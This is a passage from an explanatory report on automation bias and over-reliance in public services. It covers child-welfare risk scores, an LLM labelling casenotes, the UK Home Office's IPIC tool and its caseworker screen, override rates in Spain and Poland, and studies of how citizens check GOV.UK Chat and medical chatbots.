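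Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were handled with access to the tool than among the others. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. If the researchers had measured only how closely decisions followed the score, they might have concluded that the tool made no difference.

Grimon and Mills think the tool changed what the teams discussed. Because it summarized the family's history, workers may have spent less effort searching old records and more on what the new report added. The teams' written notes support this, since teams with the tool discussed more information that the algorithm did not use, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

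The trial also offers a counterexample to selective adherence. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, so the score seems to have countered a bias. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and although gaps in harm between groups narrowed, the change was not statistically significant.

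A related trial in Douglas County found smaller effects. According to Eiermann and colleagues, some of whom ran the trial, workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills point out that the pandemic disrupted the trial and left it too small to detect effects on children. The timing of the score may matter too. Teams in Douglas County were supposed to open it only after their discussion, when they could still use it to reconsider their decision but it was too late to help them focus on the parts of the case that needed attention.

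### Language models that read casenotes

These risk scores use coded records and leave out most of what caseworkers write. Language models can process those notes, but their mistakes in labeling text can be harder to see than a wrong number.

For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families remained in its care system for so long. Each family has a plan with goals, such as taking part in a treatment programme. The researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.1, whether each of about 6,000 notes from 100 cases showed any work towards a goal. They ran the model on local machines to keep the notes private. One researcher then labelled all the notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

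| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Agreement beyond chance (κ) | Irrelevant notes labelled as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% |

The third column gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. About half of the labels would have matched by chance, so 73% agreement is weaker than it sounds.

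The model did worse on the longer cases, which the agency was most worried about. It tended to report progress where there was none. If a goal mentioned a safety plan, the model counted almost any note about safety as progress. Because the researchers had removed names, it also could not identify which parent had done what. It missed other notes because it did not recognise the abbreviation for a hospital or the name of a legal form.

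Some disagreements had no clear answer. One family's goal was to work with a mediator on custody. The parents were in conflict, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. The agency's own staff saw arguments both for and against counting this as progress.

Moon and colleagues tested the model's labels but not how caseworkers would use them, so the study provides no direct evidence about reliance. It does show where over-reliance would do harm. A supervisor who used the labels to find stalled cases would see signs of progress in many that had stalled, and nothing would prompt a closer look.

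### Time, capacity and the right to disagree

The longest cases in the Canadian study had about 124 notes each, averaging 241 words per note, so a supervisor would have to read about 30,000 words to check those labels for one family. The school board members in the Dutch experiments had to read only a few lines. Officials seem to override an algorithm most readily when the evidence against it is already in front of them, but tools that summarise long files are most attractive where officials would have to search for that evidence.

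None of the child protection studies compared busy officials with less busy ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments from other fields in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. In both Colorado studies, several people discussed each case, and somebody could object to the score or to the team's first decision. A benefits caseworker who works through a queue alone has no colleague to object, and may have a screen on which accepting the recommendation takes fewer clicks than rejecting it. That caseworker might defer to the algorithm more often than these teams did.

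Limited capacity can also make officials look as if they distrust an algorithm when they don't. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of calls with or without the tool, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more. A worker there who passes over a family with a high score may believe the score but think another family needs the visit more. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate every child above a certain score would probably have produced worse results than letting the teams choose, though no agency in their trial applied such a rule.

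Officials can face pressure to follow an algorithm's advice even when they have the right to reject it. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. In Douglas County, where the score was only advice, one team still worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Such pressure pushes staff towards investigating, as fear of lawsuits may push radiologists towards following up an AI's flag.

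The Allegheny staff who noticed wrong scores had learned to judge a case from the call and the records alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the possibility that people who join an agency after it starts using a score may never learn to do this. Nobody has yet tested whether these newer staff catch as many errors.

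## How can a caseworker's screen tilt the decision?

A caseworker may accept a recommendation because it is right, or because accepting is less work than rejecting. The form may open with the recommended answer filled in, or the software may ask for a reason only when the caseworker disagrees. One answer may need a supervisor's approval, or the rules may not allow it at all. A daily case target favours whichever answer is quicker to give.

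A little extra work should matter only when the caseworker is nearly undecided. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong, and considers a wrong acceptance as bad as a wrong rejection. If both answers take the same effort, she should reject whenever *p* is above 50%. If rejecting takes extra effort *c*, measured as a fraction of the harm a mistake would do, she should reject only when

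*p* > (1 + *c*) / 2.

With *c* at 0.1, the threshold rises to 55%, so she changes her answer only when *p* is between 50% and 55%.

The effect could be larger if the caseworker has not yet read the file. If she needs a reason to reject but not to accept, she can accept without looking for evidence and may never find out that *p* is high.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select people for immigration enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted copies of the tool's manuals through a freedom of information request and compared them in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator (Privacy International, 2025).

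IPIC has a separate set of "business rules" for each kind of work. In the rules for preparing people's removal from the UK, a recommendation goes through these steps:

1. A manager sets up a working group for one type of enforcement action and assigns caseworkers to it. Filters, which include age and nationality, can determine whose cases come up first.
2. A caseworker opens a recommendation. Tabs cover the person's details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability.
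3. The manual tells the caseworker to consider the Home Office's other case databases too, and then decide whether the recommendation is appropriate.
4. To accept it, the caseworker does not have to give a reason.
5. To reject it, the caseworker has to choose a reason from a menu and can add a written explanation. The caseworker also has to update the other databases so that IPIC does not recommend the person again.
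6. The caseworker can put the case on hold for a short time, which also requires a reason. One option is to refer it to a manager.
7. The caseworker can change an acceptance for five days and a rejection for 20.

The written explanation is optional in this manual, and one of the menu choices is "reason not listed". Rejecting therefore takes more steps than accepting, but not necessarily much more writing.

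The manual says the reasons help the Home Office find problems in the rules or the data. But they can reveal only the problems caseworkers notice. An acceptance without a reason does not show whether the caseworker read the file.

The other manuals also require a reason only for rejections and holds, but they differ in what they tell caseworkers to check.

| Business rules | Instruction on checking before a decision | Time to change an acceptance or a rejection |
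|---|---|---|
| Preparing removals | Consider IPIC and the other databases | 5 or 20 days |
| Failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme | None | Until the next weekly batch |
| Digital reporting for people on immigration bail | Check personal details; accept only if appropriate | 5 or 20 days |
| Reporting centres | None | 5 or 20 days |
| Tracing people who have absconded | Review IPIC and the other databases | 5 or 20 days |

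The EU Settlement Scheme manual does tell caseworkers to review the data, but only before they change a decision they have already made.

*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (Privacy International, 2025) calls the required reasons and the unequal time limits "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. The argument is stronger for the reasons than for the time limits. Caseworkers have less time to correct a mistaken acceptance than a mistaken rejection, and a mistaken acceptance could lead to someone's detention or removal. But an unsure caseworker might prefer to reject, because she would have longer to change that decision. The shorter limit for acceptances may also exist only so that enforcement work can begin.

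The redactions hide what most of the tabs contain, so it is unclear whether caseworkers can see which condition produced a recommendation. That matters if the data are wrong or out of date. For example, if IPIC has not yet recorded a new asylum claim, which is a barrier to removal, a caseworker who reads only the IPIC screen would have no reason to reject the recommendation.

The Home Office also used a related tool to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The tool made a recommendation that reviewers could accept or reject, and it filled in parts of the outcome form. It also calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, staff used it for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. The Home Office says it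 stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 Home Office letter that refers to an automated recommendation.

### The Home Office's reply

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the position on IPIC that the Home Office set out during the freedom of information dispute. IPIC applies fixed conditions to people's records and is "not trained", meaning it does not learn its rules from data. Staff review every recommendation, and the Home Office encourages them to reject those they consider inappropriate. They have no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework systems.

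Fixed rules should make a recommendation easier to explain, but they don't prevent over-reliance, because people can follow a simple alert as uncritically as a complicated model. Promising that someone reviews every case also doesn't ensure that they review it carefully.

The lack of acceptance targets removes one pressure, but a target for the total number of cases would still favour the quicker answer. In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" but gives no figures for either.

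The Home Office's last point complicates the claim that accepting a recommendation is easier. The manual for digital reporting confirms that staff still have to set the person up on the system after accepting. Accepting may take longer than rejecting if the same caseworker does the setup, but it is probably quicker for the caseworker if another team does it.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC and let it keep the remaining redactions. But the ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold information, not on whether the human review met data protection law. The Home Office had told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International says the department acknowledged in its own data protection assessment that it does.

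### Where the complaint stands

Privacy International filed its data protection complaint on 18 August 2025. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with the two tools, or at least to make that processing lawful. Privacy International argues that caseworkers accept recommendations with too little scrutiny for their review to count as meaningful human involvement.

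That month, Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the claims, though its article does not quote the regulator. In March 2026, Privacy International's case page, *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still recorded no outcome. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group by Chiusi (2026) published that October, also lists IPIC among the tools that the Home Office is trialling or using.

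In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, the border watchlist Helios. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* quotes an ICO spokesperson saying the regulator is "actively engaging with the Home Office on matters relating to immigration activities". The statement does not mention IPIC, so the complaint still has no known outcome.

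The disclosed documents show that the screen gives caseworkers an incentive to accept recommendations, but not how many they accept because of it. The Home Office should be able to find out much more, because IPIC records whether staff accept, reject or hold each recommendation, and managers can download reports of this activity.

### How often officials override in Spain and Poland

Two other European systems do have published override figures. In Spain, police use VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the police protection the victim receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System*, published in 2022 by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep the assigned level in about 95% of cases. Officers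 are allowed to raise the level but not to lower it.

The one-way rule reflects a judgement that leaving a victim unprotected is worse than protecting someone who did not need it. It stops an officer from wrongly dismissing a high score, but not from accepting a score that is too low because, for example, a frightened victim left something out.

The rule also makes the 95% hard to interpret. Suppose officers wanted to raise the level in 5% of cases and lower it in another 7%. They would agree with the system in 88% of cases, but the records would still show that they kept its level in 95%.

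Poland's employment offices began profiling unemployed people in 2014. The software used registration data and interview answers to place each person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz. Niklas later attributed this to counsellors' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the system's objectivity. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government ended the practice the following year.

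Spanish officers changed the result about nine times as often as Polish counsellors, but they may not have relied on their system any less. The two systems may have been wrong at different rates, and the officials had different powers and reasons to intervene. A Polish counsellor who disagreed with a likely profile might also have influenced it through the way she recorded the interview answers, which would leave no override in the records.

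### What a low override rate can prove

Imagine three offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 50 of them. All three have an override rate of 5%.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Share of wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Office B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Office C | 200 | 50 | 0 | 75% |

Staff in Office A catch every mistake. Staff in Office B reject recommendations almost at random. Staff in Office C reject only wrong recommendations, but their system makes so many mistakes that they miss most of them. The override rate does not show these differences, and raising it would make Office A worse.

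A lack of recorded disagreement can also mean that staff had no good way to disagree. For more than a year after Helios began operating in October 2024, border officers had no effective process for reporting inaccurate records. The Home Office acknowledged that some officers may not have reported errors because they did not know how. Anyone who counted their reports would have underestimated the number of errors.

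To measure over-reliance, an office has to know which recommendations were wrong. It could take a random sample of accepted and rejected cases and ask experienced staff to decide them again without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. This would show how often caseworkers accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones. Researchers could make a rough version of this comparison after the fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool, because they could recalculate the scores.

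Later outcomes are a less reliable guide. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high, the police protect her and she is not attacked again, the rating may still have been right. If an unemployed person gets little help because of a low profile score and stays unemployed, the score may look accurate even though it contributed to that result.

As in the reader studies, the office would also need to see how caseworkers decide without the recommendation, since they might have made some of the same mistakes alone. It could withhold the recommendation in randomly selected cases.

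To test the screen itself, the Home Office could also randomly assign IPIC caseworkers to the current screen or to one that requires a reason for either accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The new screen would be better only if caseworkers rejected more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting too many of the right ones.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

An organisation could leave the screen unchanged and warn staff that the system makes mistakes, or remind them that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (2023) tested both in a personnel selection experiment at the University of Graz in Austria. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs.

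The dashboard made three mistakes per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening an applicant's own page.

All participants read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and obliged them to verify the assessment. The researchers also told this group that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

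| Average per participant | Basic information | Warned of errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

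Participants who read the warning checked more on some measures. For the first job, they opened a significantly larger number of detailed pages. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' chatbot interviews, compared with 15 seconds in the basic group. But only four of the 18 comparisons of checking between these two groups were statistically significant. The warning did not significantly improve participants' choices, although it made them rate their decisions more highly.

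The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible but had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. Mosier and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable, but *Check the box!* cites an earlier flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. The Graz researchers suggest that participants in experiments expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so a reminder would add little.

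The paper nevertheless recommends warnings to improve decisions. This recommendation rests partly on a correlation between opening more pages and choosing better applicants, but careful people may do both. The paper also recommends showing information in a less condensed form, but participants who saw three separate ratings for each applicant did not choose significantly better than those who saw a single matching score.

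The experiment could have missed a real benefit. With about 30 people per instruction group, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The task was also easy, since every group chose, on average, more than four of the five best applicants. An IPIC caseworker searching several databases has more chances to miss something, so a warning that prompts more checking could make more difference there.

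## How do citizens take answers from a chatbot?

The warning in the Graz experiment made people check more, but it did not clearly improve their choices. Governments now give similar warnings to citizens who use chatbots. A citizen who asks about tax or childcare usually knows less about the rules than a caseworker, and nobody reviews the chatbot's answer before the citizen acts on it.

The UK government has published detailed accounts of how it has tried to deal with this. Its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, uses the guidance on the government website, GOV.UK, to answer questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and released the chatbot to the public in its phone app in 2026.

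### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and an LLM then writes an answer from it. Two official accounts describe the steps: *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published in October 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

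1. The software stores about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software rejects it if it contains personal details such as an email address. An LLM then decides what kind of request it is, for example a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that the guidance can answer.
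3. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and favours more current pages.
4. The LLM writes an answer from those passages. Its instructions tell it to ignore what it learned in training.
5. A further LLM check blocks answers that give advice or fall short on language, tone or quality.
6. The user sees the answer, links to the pages behind it, and a reminder to check.

An answer can still be wrong if the software retrieves the wrong passages or the LLM leaves out a condition. The last step, human review, is meant to catch these errors. The only reviewer DSIT lists is the user, who can see the source pages and is encouraged to read them.

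### Testers who trusted the brand

In the first pilot, GDS invited 1,000 people to try a version built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that some of them underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK.

Later research found three mistaken beliefs, which GDS lists in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Some users thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Some thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought they could spot any errors.

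A warning that AI makes mistakes contradicts the belief that official answers can't be wrong. It is much less useful to people who expect to notice errors, because they can agree with the warning and still see no reason to check.

Testers had taken the GOV.UK crown logo as a sign that the chatbot was trustworthy, so GDS responded first by making the chatbot look different from the website. The designers gave it an avatar, animations and an emoji in its welcome message, and labelled it "experimental".

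They also moved the warnings into the chat, because neither a short note on the start page nor a separate "before you start" page had worked well enough. The warnings appeared one message at a time so that people could read each before the next arrived. The messages explained that an AI can hallucinate, which means stating false information as fact, and that it may do so confidently. They presented this as a limitation of all such tools. The user then had to click "I understand" or "tell me more".

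Each answer came with "check this answer" links to the GOV.UK pages behind it. The links were originally a list of sources for the development team, but testers began to follow them when they wanted more detail or reassurance.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could give inaccurate information. The Government Digital Service says this was much higher than in earlier tests, but it worded the question slightly differently in those tests, so the wording may explain part of the rise. The Service gives neither the earlier figure nor the number of participants.

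### Better answers and shorter warnings

GDS then ran two more pilots, which it describes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). On the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in the phone app, 641 people asked 2,670. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, nine get a flawed one and 12 get none.

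These are the government's own figures. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and some of the automated scoring used another LLM. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Many of the flawed answers cover only part of the question.

Users' opinions of the chatbot barely changed as its accuracy improved. In the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%. The later survey seems to have had only 45 responses, so the true share who found the chatbot useful could plausibly be between 59% and 84%. The app users may also have expected more from a chatbot by then, or disliked waiting an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. But if people can't tell flawed answers from accurate ones, greater accuracy would not make them more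 satisfied.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the chatbot to its app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched it on 14 May. In the weeks after the March release, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The app has less room for warnings than the web version. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS says it condensed the three introductory messages into one and removed the avatar from the chat. New users see three screens. One describes what the chatbot is for, one says that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources, and one explains how GDS uses their conversations. GDS says the shorter text is just as clear, but it does not report how many app users understand that answers can be wrong.

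The designers also wanted the app version to be "recognisably within the GOV.UK brand", although the brand had led early testers to trust the chatbot too much. Some users told them it felt more capable than they had expected a government chatbot to be.

### What outside testers found

LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that, soon after the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked the chatbot a series of questions, including whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, but people lose their eligibility entirely at £100,000. The digital government minister, Ian Murray, said the chatbot was more accurate than humans. Neidle's example shows that an error can cost people a lot of money, but questions chosen by an expert can't establish how often the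 chatbot is wrong.

*Government launches AI chatbot*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, found mistakes that would be harder to notice. When asked about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for registering, but it did not say that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Everything in the answer was true, so nothing in it would prompt a landlord to look further. Radiologists face a similar problem when the software leaves a tumour unmarked.

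Which? also points out that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC, the tax authority, can be bound by wrong advice it gave only if relying on that advice was reasonable. People are unlikely to be able to show this because the app keeps telling them to double-check, so the reminders protect HMRC even when people ignore them.

### A warning that did not lower trust

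The government's tests show that many people understood the warnings, but they do not show whether the warnings changed what people did. In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests policies and services through experiments, ran a randomised trial comparing chatbots with and without a warning (*AI chatbots in public services*, 2023).

The 5,019 participants used government web pages to answer three multiple-choice questions about a rent increase and three about a health problem. One group saw only the pages. Two groups also had a chatbot in the corner of the screen, plain for one group and with a cartoon character for the other. It opened by itself if they ignored it for 15 seconds. The last two groups had a chatbot that filled the page, and one of these versions also stated the risks of AI.

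About 40% of the people who saw a chatbot sent it a message. The rate was around half for full-page chatbots and 26% to 31% for chatbots in the corner of the page. On average, people with access to a chatbot answered fewer questions correctly than people without one. But among people with access, those who used the chatbot scored higher than those who didn't.

The two results are compatible even if the chatbot lowered its users' scores. Suppose that 40% of people are careful and would score 5 out of 6 without a chatbot, while the rest would score 4. The average is 4.4. If only the careful people use the chatbot and their score drops to 4.6, the average falls to 4.24, yet the users still beat the others by 0.6 points. The chatbot may instead have helped its users and distracted everyone else. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it randomized only access to the chatbot, and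 participants chose for themselves whether to use it.

The task also left little for the chatbots to help with, since the answers were already on the page. The Behavioural Insights Team expects larger benefits when people have to search a whole website, as they do with GOV.UK Chat.

Access to a chatbot also made people more likely to agree that AI is trustworthy. In the group without one, 46% agreed, compared with 53% to 56% of those given a corner chatbot and 59% of those given a full-page one, whether or not it stated the risks. Stating the risks also made almost no difference to how people rated the information. Of those shown the risks, 89% found the information trustworthy, compared with 90% of those given the full-page version without them and 92% of those with no chatbot.

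Participants came to trust AI more even though access to it had lowered their scores. They may simply have enjoyed using it, as more of them found the task easy. The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that using a chatbot changes attitudes more than being told about its risks, and recommends that government use simple AI tools to build trust. But more trust is useful only if the tool is reliable and people can notice when it fails. The trial measured attitudes and test scores but not whether participants accepted wrong answers from the chatbot, so it provides no direct evidence about over-reliance.

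A government may have to tell people that a service uses AI, but this trial gives little reason to think a notice will make them more cautious.

### Who opens the links?

A warning could still work if it sends people to the source. GDS analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web pilot, but its published findings do not show how often people opened the links, only that users appreciated being able to double-check answers easily.

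Android users who navigate with an external keyboard cannot select individual links in the Gov.uk chatbot's answers, according to the app's March 2026 accessibility statement, which is cited in Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*.

Studies of other systems published in 2026 give very different rates.

| Study | Setting | How often people consulted sources |
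|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors* | Google searches with an AI summary | Clicked a cited source on 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging answers from nine chatbots | Clicked about 12% with ChatGPT, the highest rate |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | 208 people with evidence in the same window | 64% opened both documents for every claim |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) recorded what a panel of people did during ordinary searches. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing (26% against 16%). The summaries may not have caused the difference, because the searches that produce them may be simpler. Many searches also matter less than a question about benefits or tax.

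In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), the researchers asked students to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, which gave them more reason to check. The students still rarely opened the references, and were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were poor. However, the study had only 12 students, and some may have felt able to judge answers to the general knowledge questions, such as why leaves change colour, without checking.

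In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, all but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence. Warren and colleagues think it helped that the documents opened beside the AI's verdict instead of on another website. The task also mattered, since participants were asked to decide whether to use the AI's prediction and had up to five minutes for each one.

Even after opening the evidence, people used the AI's prediction in 36% of the cases where it was wrong. They opened all the documents 83% of the time when the AI gave no explanation, compared with 55% to 57% when it gave one in ordinary language. A GOV.UK Chat answer is a fluent explanation of the guidance, so it may discourage checking in the same way.

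People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (r = −0.29). The correlation is fairly weak, but it suggests that users who trust GOV.UK Chat because of its brand may be the least likely to open its links.

Sources can influence people who never open them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which answers with sources led to less over-reliance, although participants clicked a source only 22% to 28% of the time. However, the researchers had made sure that the sources contained correct information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that newer models cited at least one web page in most of their answers when instructed to do so, and GPT-5 did in 97.8%, but how often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy.

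People may also misread signs of reliability. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels that show an AI's confidence. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already verified its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Even a well-calibrated score could then lead her to check too little.

The same researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 1,000 US users of AI. Most said they checked answers at least some of the time. This is hard to compare with the click rates because people can check elsewhere and may overstate how often they do. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever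 label they saw.

### Can checking make up for errors?

Suppose users check 12% of GOV.UK Chat's answers, the rate at which the students clicked ChatGPT's references, and catch every flaw in the answers they check. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, they catch 12 and miss 88. When accuracy was 76%, 240 answers would have been flawed. To leave only 100 of those undetected, users would have had to check 58% of all answers without missing a flaw. The improvement in accuracy therefore probably prevented far more errors than the links could have.

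Checking an answer also takes time. DSIT says that GOV.UK Chat was faster than browsing the website and about as fast as using its search function, so someone who asks the chatbot and then reads the source pages may save no time. GDS could reduce the effort by showing the relevant passage under the answer, much as the fact-checking experiment did. Users could then see immediately if the guidance contradicted the answer, although a condition the answer left out might be in another passage.

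### When the chatbot knows and the user doesn't find out

People can also end up with a wrong answer even when the chatbot can give the right one. The clearest evidence is a 2026 trial in Nature Medicine by the University of Oxford and others. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by three doctors. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

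Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

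| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Up to about 48% | No significant difference |

The 48% is an estimate based on the finding that people using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using an LLM. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

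The comparison with the models alone is less fair, because doctors had already put the important details in the description the models received. The models were also much better at naming conditions than at choosing what to do. Someone who followed GPT-4o's direct advice every time would have chosen wrongly in more than a third of cases.

Participants lost useful information at two points. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers.

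The first loss happened mostly because participants left things out. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could suggest. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms, but patients often don't know which ones matter.

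The models also caused some of the loss. In two of the 30 conversations, they gave a correct suggestion first, then added wrong ones as the participant provided more details. In two others, they gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In an atypical and especially dangerous case, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could have known that a slightly different message would produce the opposite advice.

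The second loss happened when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random, relying too much on wrong suggestions and too little on right ones. Two participants seem to have judged the AI as they would a person, and one of them explained that it "seemed pretty confident".

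The participants were not ill, and they described someone else's symptoms from a page of text. Real patients can examine themselves and have more reason to take care, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The trial cannot show whether patients would do better or worse than the participants did.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether the people who use them will do better.

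Researchers have tested newer models, mostly without real users. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluated a tool based on GPT-5.2 that asks patients follow-up questions, which could reduce the first loss, but GPT-5.2 also played the patients. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot a single message, so it did not test what happens over a conversation. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models and real people.

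The Oxford trial shows why simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people. When the researchers replaced participants with LLMs, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the rate for human participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did in it. Exam questions were also a poor guide to how people would do. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it succeeded in the matching scenario.

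People are already using chatbots for health information, before better trials have been done. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

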